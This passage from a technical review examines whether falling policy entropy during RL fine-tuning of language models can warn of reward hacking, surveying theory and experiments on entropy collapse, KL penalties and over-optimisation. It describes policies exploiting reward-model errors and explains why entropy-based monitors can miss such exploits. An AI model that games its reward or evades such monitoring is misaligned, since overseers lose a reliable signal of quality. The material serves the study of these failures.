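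*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of changing a single logit, then extends the analysis to GRPO. A small increase in the logit of an action $a$ raises entropy if the action's surprise, $-\ln\pi(a)$, is greater than the current entropy, and lowers entropy if it is smaller. The exploit in the table starts with a surprise of 2.30, when entropy is 0.94. The two become equal at about 1.09, where entropy peaks.

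Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on verifiable rewards. They used GRPO without clipping and treated each whole response as one action. The covariance and the step-by-step fall in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answers were usually right.

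They chose maths and coding tasks partly to avoid reward hacking, and by default they trained without a KL penalty. Their experiment therefore shows how accurate rewards affect entropy. The formula also applies to RLHF, because it uses the advantage regardless of where the reward comes from. But the covariance may not stay positive in RLHF, because a reward model can overrate something the policy rarely writes.

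Other experiments fit the theory less closely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally small rank correlations between changes in entropy and the covariance terms across several training runs. The suggested explanation is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the runs used a different optimiser. The derivation also gives every action in every state its own logit. In a neural network, an update that changes one token's logit changes many others, because they share parameters. The formula explains why entropy tends to rise or fall, but it is too rough to predict individual steps. It also leaves out PPO's clipping, which has its own effect on entropy.

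### Collapse among equally good answers

The covariance formula describes one training step. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about many steps in a simple case, where a policy chooses among $K$ good answers, each with a reward of 1, and one bad answer with a reward of 0. The policy trains with GRPO or with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which makes a sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Without a KL penalty, and with a small enough step size, the probability of one good answer is certain to approach 1. Entropy therefore goes to zero, even though all the good answers earn the same reward.

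The proof shows that the bad answer's probability falls to zero, since its logit can only go down. Chance decides which of the good answers comes to dominate. An answer that happens to be sampled slightly more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. Dang and colleagues show that the odds against the leading answer shrink on average at every step, eventually to zero.

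Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same loop without the role of chance. If $p_i$ and $a_i$ are the probability and advantage of outcome $i$, exact gradient ascent on expected reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose two good outcomes, each with a reward of 1, have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad outcome with a reward of 0 has 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so the more likely good outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both have the same reward.

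Equally good outcomes drift apart only while some worse outcome remains, which qualifies Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change. The drift also slows as the worse outcome disappears. In the example, by the time the bad outcome is down to 2%, the good ones are at about 73% and 25%, and the rate has dropped from 0.04 to about 0.01. Sinha and colleagues' equation also covers only expected reward, so it doesn't describe training with a KL penalty in the objective.

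Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four symmetrical areas of high reward. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus.

A policy can also keep losing diversity after it has stopped improving. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward for each valid path. Their analysis shows that policy gradient training can continue to reduce diversity after the model reaches 100% accuracy on the training problems. A KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy. The model was small and the reward verifiable, but the result depends on the policy-gradient method, which RLHF also uses. It suggests that a long, steady decline in entropy can be a by-product of continuing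 to train a policy that already does the task well.

### When the KL penalty still allows collapse

A KL penalty changes these results because the optimum then depends on the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic one. This only rules out an entropy of exactly zero. In the first worked example, a $\beta$ of 0.05 leaves each of the other three answers with a probability of about two in a billion, and entropy is about 0.0000001 nats, which is too low for any monitoring tool to distinguish from collapse.

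GX-Chen and colleagues worked out when the optimum is narrow in practice. The total $Z$ cancels when two responses are compared, leaving

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on $\beta$ and the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. Learned reward models output continuous scores, so exact ties are rare, and a small $\beta$ gives the higher-scoring of the two responses nearly all of their combined probability even when the difference is trivial. Some of those differences will be reward-model noise unrelated to quality.

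If two responses earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct answers keep their original proportions. When the reference model strongly prefers one correct answer, the optimal policy will be nearly as lopsided, and removing the incorrect answers may leave very little entropy.

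Two responses that differ in both reward and reference probability are equally likely when $\beta$ equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. For the exploit in the table, that is $1/(\ln 0.7 - \ln 0.1) = 0.51$, the crossover noted earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, where the formula predicted a switch at $\beta = 0.132$. The policy gave more probability to the region that was more likely under the reference model at $\beta = 0.15$, and to the higher-reward region at $\beta = 0.10$. In RLHF, a rare exploit becomes more common than the honest answer when $\beta$ falls below this threshold.

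The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the result as probability concentrating on "a single high-reward region". A region can contain many responses, so token entropy may stay high after such a collapse, as in the earlier job advice example.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a prompt asking for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most of them settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The optimum can't explain a run that settled on 2, because with equal rewards it never makes the initially less likely answer the more likely one. A more plausible cause is the kind of chance reinforcement that Dang and colleagues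 describe.

In another experiment, closer to RLHF, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts against a learned reward model and scored the results with a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

| | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct $n$-grams | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
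| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 |

The policies' outputs became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. The second model's scores didn't fall, so this loss of variety in meaning occurred without any measured over-optimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues didn't report policy entropy for these runs, but the two diversity measures moved in opposite directions, which suggests that entropy could have failed to show the loss.

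All of this assumes that the network can represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where it can't, with a reward of 1 for a valid response and 0 otherwise. Training can then reach only the policies that the network can represent, and a small $\beta$ favours the one with the highest share of valid responses, however far that policy is from the reference model.

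Suppose a varied policy is 95% valid with a KL divergence of 0.5, and a narrow one is 99% valid with a KL divergence of 3. The narrow policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ drops below $0.04/2.5 = 0.016$. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. In RLHF, a narrow policy could likewise score higher by exploiting an error in the reward model a little more reliably than a varied one.

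### When falling likelihood raises entropy

Reinforcement learning also pushes down responses that score badly, and this can have the opposite effect on entropy. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, state the condition as a lemma. If the log-probabilities of likely responses are falling relative to those of unlikely ones, so that

$$\text{Cov}\Big(\ln \pi_t(y),\; \frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi_t(y)\Big) < 0,$$

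then entropy is rising. If a policy moves from probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% to 80%, 10% and 10%, for instance, its entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.64 nats. The lemma rests on the same identity as the result of Cui and colleagues, since the rate of change of entropy is exactly minus this covariance.

Good responses can lose probability even when the reward scores them correctly. An update that makes a bad response less likely also affects responses with similar internal representations, because they depend on many of the same parameters. Li and colleagues show that if the bad responses overlap strongly enough with the rest of the group, the group's average log-probability falls, and correct responses can also become less likely.

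Li and colleagues observed the consequences in agents trained to do simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy fell while the agents learned the required format, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided. The researchers examined 1,024 samples from each of several checkpoints and found that during the rises, the agents repeated more sentences and more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. Reward often stalled or fell at the same time. An alarm triggered by falling entropy would not have gone off during these rises, even though quality was getting worse.

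These agents were trained on task rewards, and Li and colleagues found that good and bad responses overlapped more in agent tasks than in other language-model tasks. RLHF on single answers may therefore not show the same cycles. But the lemma applies to any training method, including DPO. It is also consistent with Shi and colleagues' second warning sign, a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens.

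### Testing the three premises

Falling entropy can warn of reward hacking only if exploits are narrow, hacking concentrates the policy, and real improvement concentrates it less.

Theory cannot settle whether exploits are narrow, because that depends on which mistakes a particular reward model makes. But it does show how much their narrowness affects entropy. Suppose 1,000 padded versions of a response earn the same top score and are equally likely under the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy spreads evenly over all of them, and its response entropy approaches $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats. If their scores differ by 0.1 instead and $\beta$ is 0.01, the top-scoring version is $e^{10}$ times as likely as one that scores 0.1 lower. Weak regularisation can therefore make a broad exploit narrow by amplifying small differences in score.

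The claim that hacking concentrates the policy holds up better, though it depends on timing. Once a policy has moved almost entirely to an exploit, its entropy is lower than before if the exploit responses are less varied than the ones they replaced. Entropy can rise during the shift, and if the exploit starts out rare and removes little variety, the rise can last until hacks are common. A warning system might do better to watch for a rise followed by a fall, the pattern that Shi and colleagues reported for top-ten entropy. But the same pattern appears whenever the policy learns to favour a good answer that it rarely gave before.

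These results do not support the idea that honest improvement concentrates the policy less than reward hacking does. Reinforcing a correct answer that the model already prefers lowers entropy faster than reinforcing a rare exploit, and a policy can collapse onto one of several equally good answers. Experiments on verifiable rewards are consistent with this. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, and the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems.

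Policy entropy measures how concentrated a policy's outputs are, so even a perfect measurement of it cannot show whether those outputs are good. Two training runs could have the same starting model, prompts, reward scores and random seed, and differ only in whether the highest-scoring answer is the best available or an exploit. Every sampled response and every update would be identical, so the runs would have the same entropy, KL divergence and proxy reward curves, and no entropy threshold could tell them apart. Entropy can still be useful if the errors of real reward models differ from their correct judgements in some regular way, for example by rewarding a few stock phrases where people would accept many different answers. Only experiments that measure true quality alongside entropy can show whether such a difference exists.

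## Controlled RLHF experiments that track entropy and output quality

Few RLHF experiments record both entropy and true quality. Studies of over-optimisation usually plot quality against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did. Rafailov and colleagues compared runs at different KL budgets, and Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had gone. According to Wang and colleagues, alignment frameworks also track KL divergence by default, although severe over-optimisation happens even under strict KL limits.

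One study tested entropy as a warning sign in GPT-2-sized models. Three other experiments recorded some form of entropy alongside a judge's assessment of the answers, and a fourth measured entropy before and after a period of online training. The results of these four experiments differ on whether entropy rises or falls when quality drops.

### Runs in which entropy and quality fell together

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports the oldest result and the one closest to the hypothesis. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model with PPO, on prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used a plain version of PPO, and human and GPT-4 judges compared its answers with the starting model's. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but the judges did not find the answers better. The policy had settled into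 fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, which the researchers call pattern collapse. Its responses were longer, its KL divergence higher and its perplexity lower.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. When a policy scores its own responses, that average is the sampled entropy estimate, so lower perplexity means lower entropy, the direction the hypothesis predicts. The "Canberra" response from the earlier worked example has a sampled mean of 0.273 nats, so its perplexity is $e^{0.273} = 1.31$.

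The timing is less encouraging, because the metrics changed markedly when reward and human judgement diverged, with no sign that the fall in perplexity came first. False alarms also look likely. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of constraining PPO, some of which kept training stable for much longer. Early in training, response length and perplexity changed in the same way under every method, so a rule that reacted to this change would have stopped the stable runs as well as the unstable ones.

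Shi and colleagues tracked their runs every 50 steps, which gives a finer picture of timing. To estimate win probability, they used a reward model not used in training to compare the policy's answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. With DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO with a squared loss), entropy over the ten most likely tokens rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. In the 35-billion-parameter runs, entropy fell clearly after 500 steps in one setting of each method, and win probability declined with it. In some of the 7-billion-parameter runs, both entropy and win probability later recovered.

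Their explanation resembles the worked example in which a rare exploit overtook the usual answer. Training lowers the probability of tokens in the preferred responses, which at first makes the probabilities of the top ten tokens more even. Once other tokens become more likely than these preferred ones, they start to dominate and entropy drops. Distinct $n$-grams across the outputs kept rising throughout, so the wording became more varied even as the text got worse.

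An entropy turning point that coincides with the peak in quality gives almost no advance warning. It could still be useful, since measuring entropy takes much less work than judging hundreds of comparisons. But the turning point did not appear with every method. Shi and colleagues also trained with a hinge loss, which stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. In those runs entropy kept rising, but quality could still fall as probability shifted away from the top ten tokens, so an alarm set for falling entropy would have missed the decline.

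### An entropy reward in place of the KL penalty

Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Barış Akgün found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (September 2025). They started from a theoretical question about SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which trains on preference pairs, as DPO does, but without a reference model.

DPO comes from the RLHF objective with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the penalty with a reward for entropy, so that the policy maximises

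$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi; x).$$

The optimum is $\pi(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$. This is the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective with a reference model that gives every response the same weight. Taking logarithms turns it into a formula for the reward, $r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha \ln Z(x)$. Only differences in reward matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

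$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

SimPO fits this formula to the preference data with two changes. It divides each log-probability by the response's length, and it subtracts a fixed margin from the difference so that the preferred response has to score clearly higher. Çağatan and Akgün stress that these changes are practical fixes and do not follow from the derivation.

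SimPO works well offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün wanted to know whether the same objective would work online, where the policy writes new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained models from Pythia, an open family built for research, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the algorithm was RLOO. Each summary earned

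$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The second term is $\beta$ times the sampled entropy estimate for that response. Without the division by length, the policy could have collected more of this reward simply by writing more. The researchers tried six values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5, and compared these runs with ordinary RLHF at a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against the dataset's reference summaries.

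| Model | Entropy reward, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy reward, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

The policies were rewarded for entropy, and the entropy term rose in the over-optimised runs but fell in the stable ones. An alarm for falling entropy would therefore have flagged the stable runs instead of the over-optimised ones.

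The entropy reward does not explain why the stable runs were stable. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point about as much without the entropy reward as with it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point at any entropy coefficient, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

The researchers report one win rate for each setting, so their data link rising entropy to a bad final policy but don't show whether entropy started rising before quality started falling.

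### Why the entropy-rewarded runs failed

Çağatan and Akgün ran further tests to find out whether the objective itself was the cause. They measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy, which shows how much each update changes it. These changes stayed bounded in the KL-penalised runs, even when a looser penalty eventually led to over-optimisation. The changes kept growing in the runs with an entropy reward, including those that had looked healthy early on.

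PPO-style clipping, which their training code also uses, might have been too loose to contain the drift. At the default range of 0.2, an update gains nothing from moving a token's probability more than 20% in the rewarded direction. When the researchers cut the range to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, drift still grew and the policy still over-optimised. This control is weaker than it looks, because clipping acts only after a probability has left the permitted range. The first gradient step on each batch starts from an unchanged policy, so clipping doesn't affect it, however narrow the range.

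In a more informative test, Çağatan and Akgün penalised entropy instead of rewarding it and kept everything else the same. For the 1-billion-parameter model at $10^{-6}$, where every run with an entropy reward had failed, training was stable with penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. With 0.05, the win rate was competitive with that of ordinary KL-penalised RLHF. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled its progress.

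For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient produced a stable improvement. The smallest coefficient stalled learning and coefficients of 0.1 or more led to over-optimisation, the opposite of what a stronger constraint should do. Over-optimisation at this size therefore happened both when training rewarded entropy and when it penalised it. Çağatan and Akgün show no entropy curves for the flipped runs, so it isn't clear whether entropy rose in the failed runs despite the penalty.

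They attribute this to the entropy reward's lack of a "restoring force". Suppose a 50-token summary has an average log-probability of −1 per token under both the policy and the reference model. The policy then drifts into garbled text that averages −2 per token under the policy and −3.5 under the reference model. With a weight of 0.05, the KL penalty on the summary rises from zero to $0.05 \times 50 \times 1.5 = 3.75$ points, which pushes the policy back. With the same weight, the entropy reward rises from 0.05 to 0.10 points, which slightly favors the drift. The entropy reward pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over all token sequences, nearly all of which are gibberish.

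SimPO also lacks this force. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that it still works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin limit how far the policy can usefully move. But these limits are weak. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it over-optimised at every margin, and larger margins made the problem worse. The model did well at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

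### How reliable the result is

Each setting had a single random seed, and RLHF results can vary widely between seeds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) repeated the same KL-penalised training with five seeds. The median policy won 51.5% of comparisons with its starting model, but win rates ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one seed's policy hacked its reward. A single run could have suggested either that the method fails or that nothing was wrong.

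Independent random failures of this kind are a poor explanation for the 2.8-billion-parameter results. If each run had a one-in-five chance of failing, all six would fail about once in 16,000 attempts. But the runs may not have been independent. Runs at one model size would normally share a starting model and a reward model, and a flaw in either could have spoiled all six.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model's result is odd because the smaller and larger models behaved alike. Policy size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and reward-model quality doesn't obviously explain the pattern. Çağatan and Akgün followed a training recipe from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues. In that paper, reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences about 40% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 73% at 2.8 billion and 77% at 6.9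 billion. If reward-model quality were the cause, the smallest model should have had the most trouble. Çağatan and Akgün call the pattern striking but acknowledge that they can't separate it from variation between runs.

The evidence also comes from one model family and one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. The researchers tried to add a dialogue dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but could not get the standard DPO baseline to work on it. They describe the link between entropy and hacking as correlational. The sign-flip test gives some evidence of a causal link for the 1-billion-parameter model, where penalizing entropy prevented the failure.

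### What carries over to ordinary KL-penalised training

The reward in these runs included an entropy bonus, so a policy could have raised its entropy just to increase its reward. The rise would then result from the set-up rather than from hacking. However, the bonus does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the stable runs lost entropy despite having the same bonus, and the bonus was sometimes very small. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so entropy per token cannot exceed $\ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$ nats. With a coefficient of 0.01, a policy could gain at most about 0.11 points by becoming completely random.

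An entropy log from a zero-coefficient run that over-optimised would settle the matter, but Çağatan and Akgün describe zero-coefficient training only for the lower learning rate, where the policy was stable anyway. The closest substitute is the flipped run with a coefficient of 0.01, which is almost no regularisation and still left the policy too loosely constrained at $10^{-6}$. This suggests that the 1-billion-parameter model would have over-optimised at this learning rate even without an entropy reward.

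Ordinary RLHF also rewards entropy, because a KL penalty includes an entropy bonus. In the KL-penalised runs, this bonus had a weight of 0.05 on every token. The entropy-reward runs averaged over tokens instead, so even the largest coefficient, 0.5, comes to only $0.5/53 = 0.009$ per token in a summary of maximum length. The stable KL-penalised runs therefore rewarded entropy more than five times as strongly per token as any of the runs that failed. So the two sets of runs differed in more than the presence of a reference model, contrary to what Çağatan and Akgün write, and a reward for entropy is not enough to cause the failure. The failed runs had no penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

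Their result is therefore most relevant to training with no KL penalty or a very weak one, such as GRPO with TRL's default settings. Little or nothing stops a policy trained that way from drifting into improbable text, and its entropy may rise as it drifts. An effective KL penalty discourages that drift, so the experiment offers little guidance about which way entropy would move if a policy trained with one hacked its reward in some other way. Some of Çağatan and Akgün's KL-penalised runs did over-optimise when the researchers loosened the penalty. Entropy curves for those runs would have been the most direct evidence, but the researchers plotted only KL divergence.

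A KL penalty does not always prevent the drift. Huang and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO and a KL weight of 0.05, and their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. The penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, yet their total reward was still higher than that of better-behaved runs. Their summaries won less than 20% of GPT-judged comparisons with the reference summaries. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

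Huang and colleagues did not report entropy for these policies, and the KL divergence doesn't determine it. A policy might assign very high probability to leaving out the spaces, which would lower entropy. It might also spread its probability over more possible next tokens, because it was trained on little text in this form, and that would raise entropy. The outputs share a format but vary widely in content, so the exploit doesn't fit neatly with the assumption that exploits occupy a small region of possible outputs.

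Such differences may explain why the experiments disagree. The plain PPO runs in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also lacked the KL penalty that Zheng and colleagues added later, but their entropy fell. The policy had found fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, and repeating a pattern makes each token easier to predict. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar text can become less predictable instead. To choose between an alarm for falling entropy and one for rising entropy, an engineer would have to guess which kind of exploit would occur.

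The practical guide *What Broke & Why* treats entropy collapse and reward hacking as separate problems, and lists entropy collapse among failures of exploration. For reward hacking through repetitive text, it gives a flat or rising reward, rising KL divergence and nonsensical outputs as early signs, but not a change in entropy.

### Whether low entropy makes a policy hack more

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious preference training leaves a policy with low entropy, and that this low entropy causes more severe reward hacking when online training begins. If this were right, entropy at the start of online training would help predict how severe the hacking will be.

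They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using DPO at three values of $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference model. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers with preference labels from an AI model. Each of the three policies then trained online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured true quality by accuracy on the same kind of problem. The reward therefore came from learned preference models, as in RLHF, but quality could be verified.

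| DPO $\beta$ | Cumulative hacking damage | Change in entropy during online training | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | −0.004 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | about 0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | +0.0025 | 2.09 |

The damage score rises with $\beta$, but entropy is unlikely to be the cause. After DPO, all three policies had entropies between 0.81 and 0.82, and a gap of about 0.01 is probably too small to explain a damage score that is nearly five times as high. During online training, entropy rose slightly in the policy with the most damage and fell in the one with the least, which is the reverse of the entropy collapse that Sahoo and colleagues describe as the mechanism.

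Their measurement may not capture policy entropy. As written, their formula averages over positions in the GSM8K prompts, not in the policy's answers, so there is little reason to expect a difference between the three policies.

The theory behind the claim has a sign error. Sahoo and colleagues state as a proposition that entropy falls, or at least does not rise, as $\beta$ increases. The proof in their appendix arrives at

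$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\text{Var}(r) \ge 0,$$

which means that entropy rises with $\beta$ or stays the same. They nevertheless conclude that the proof confirms the proposition. The derivation also omits the reference model's term from the entropy, so it applies only when the reference model is uniform. With that term included, entropy can move in either direction, as it did in the earlier example of a rare flattering exploit.

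Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, with a p-value below 0.05. Three points can't reach that significance, because three values have only six possible orders, so a perfectly increasing order turns up by chance one time in six. Any two quantities that both rise across three points will also have a perfect rank correlation, whether or not either affects the other.

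The damage score also has problems. To calculate it, Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true reward by the size of their starting values, subtract the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and add up the positive differences over the run. The difference was negative for most of training. They take this to mean that the proxy overestimated true performance, but by their own definition it means that the proxy had grown less than true performance.

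For the policy with the lowest $\beta$, the difference at one point reached about −3 million. The formula adds about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to each starting value to avoid division by zero, so the first measured accuracy was probably zero and a later one 36%, which would produce that figure. The score ignores negative differences, so every evaluation in which this policy solved any problems would then have counted as no damage. The policy may rank as the safest of the three only because its first measurement happened to be zero.

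The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the DPO stage, because the same $\beta$ scaled the penalty for drift during online training. The three policies therefore differed both in how they started and in the penalty they trained under. A proper test would start with policies that have clearly different entropies, measured on their own answers, and apply the same online penalty to all of them.

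## Experiments with entropy as a regulariser

If low entropy makes a policy hack its reward more, training that keeps entropy up should reduce hacking. Researchers designed most methods for keeping entropy up to help reasoning models explore, and the studies below tested those methods only on verifiable rewards. Four other methods use human or AI preferences, and two of them are meant specifically to reduce reward hacking.

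### Bonuses and targets

The simplest method adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the average token entropy and $\alpha$ is a small coefficient. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses 0.001 in its comparison runs. At a position with entropy $H_t$, the bonus changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

$$\alpha\,\pi(v)\,\big(-\ln \pi(v) - H_t\big).$$

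An entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$ raises the logits of unlikely tokens and lowers those of likely ones. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bonus contributes a gradient of $0.198\,\alpha$ to the rarer token's logit. At 99.9% and 0.1%, the gradient is $0.007\,\alpha$, about 29 times weaker. A fixed bonus therefore has the least effect on a policy that has already collapsed. It also raises the logits of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense.

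Entropy can instead be added to the reward, giving each response an extra $-\alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x)$. Çağatan and Akgün used a length-normalised version of this in the online runs that over-optimised. A bonus in the loss flattens the token distributions along the sampled responses, whereas a term in the reward also reinforces earlier tokens that lead to uncertain continuations. A policy can therefore increase its reward by steering towards open-ended topics.

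A related method gives larger advantages to tokens drawn from high-entropy distributions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that this can backfire. Updates to these tokens change entropy the most, so the extra weight makes entropy fall faster once it starts to fall.

A fixed coefficient is hard to choose, because a large one makes entropy shoot up and a small one has no effect. He and colleagues (2025) let the coefficient adapt to a target entropy $\delta$. As *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* sets out the rule, the bonus at step $k$ has weight $c_k$ when entropy is below $\delta$ and zero otherwise, and

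$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < \delta,\\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k \ge \delta.\end{cases}$$

Suppose $c$ starts at zero, $\Delta$ is 0.001 and entropy stays below the target for five updates. The coefficient climbs to 0.005. When entropy recovers, the bonus switches off at once and $c$ falls by 0.001 per update. (A stopping rule can use the same lever, returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with a larger bonus.)

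When a controller adjusts the entropy coefficient to keep entropy near a target, the entropy curve is nearly useless as a warning sign because it looks much the same whatever the policy is learning. The coefficient might still be informative, because it shows how strongly the rest of the training is pushing entropy down.

### Limits on the tokens that lower entropy

Other methods leave the objective unchanged and restrict particular updates. The default clipping in PPO and GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability passes 1.2 times its value at sampling. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach 1.2 times that value, so the upper limit restricts only less likely tokens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO by Yu and colleagues (2025), raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, a setting known as clip-higher. If every batch raised a rewarded token's probability by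 the maximum allowed, the token would go from 1% to 50% in about 16 batches instead of 22.

When the reward is verifiable, a rare token that gets reinforced has usually helped produce a correct answer. But a learned reward may reinforce rare tokens that belong to an exploit, like the rare flattering reply in the earlier worked example, and clip-higher would let the policy adopt that exploit sooner.

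Clipping also changes entropy when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model on real ones. In both cases, clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy and clipping at the lower limit raised it. Part of any entropy curve therefore reflects the clipping settings, so a threshold tuned under one pair of limits may not work under another.

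Clip-Cov and KL-Cov come from Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance formula for changes in entropy. Both methods score every token in a batch by its contribution to that covariance:

$$\big(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\,\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks a few tokens at random from those with scores in a chosen high range, and drops them from the gradient. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.02% of them in the settings that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* lists, and penalises their drift from the policy that generated the batch. That policy is very recent, so KL-Cov does not tie the model to its starting point as the KL penalty in RLHF does.

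If the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero, a near-certain token in a response with an advantage of 1 scores at most 0.3. A token with a probability of 1% in a response with an advantage of −1 scores 4.3. The highest scores therefore tend to go to unlikely tokens in responses with negative advantages, which the update would have made even less likely. In RLHF, protecting these tokens from the update would preserve alternatives to whatever the reward model favours, including bad ones.

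### Accuracy at different levels of entropy

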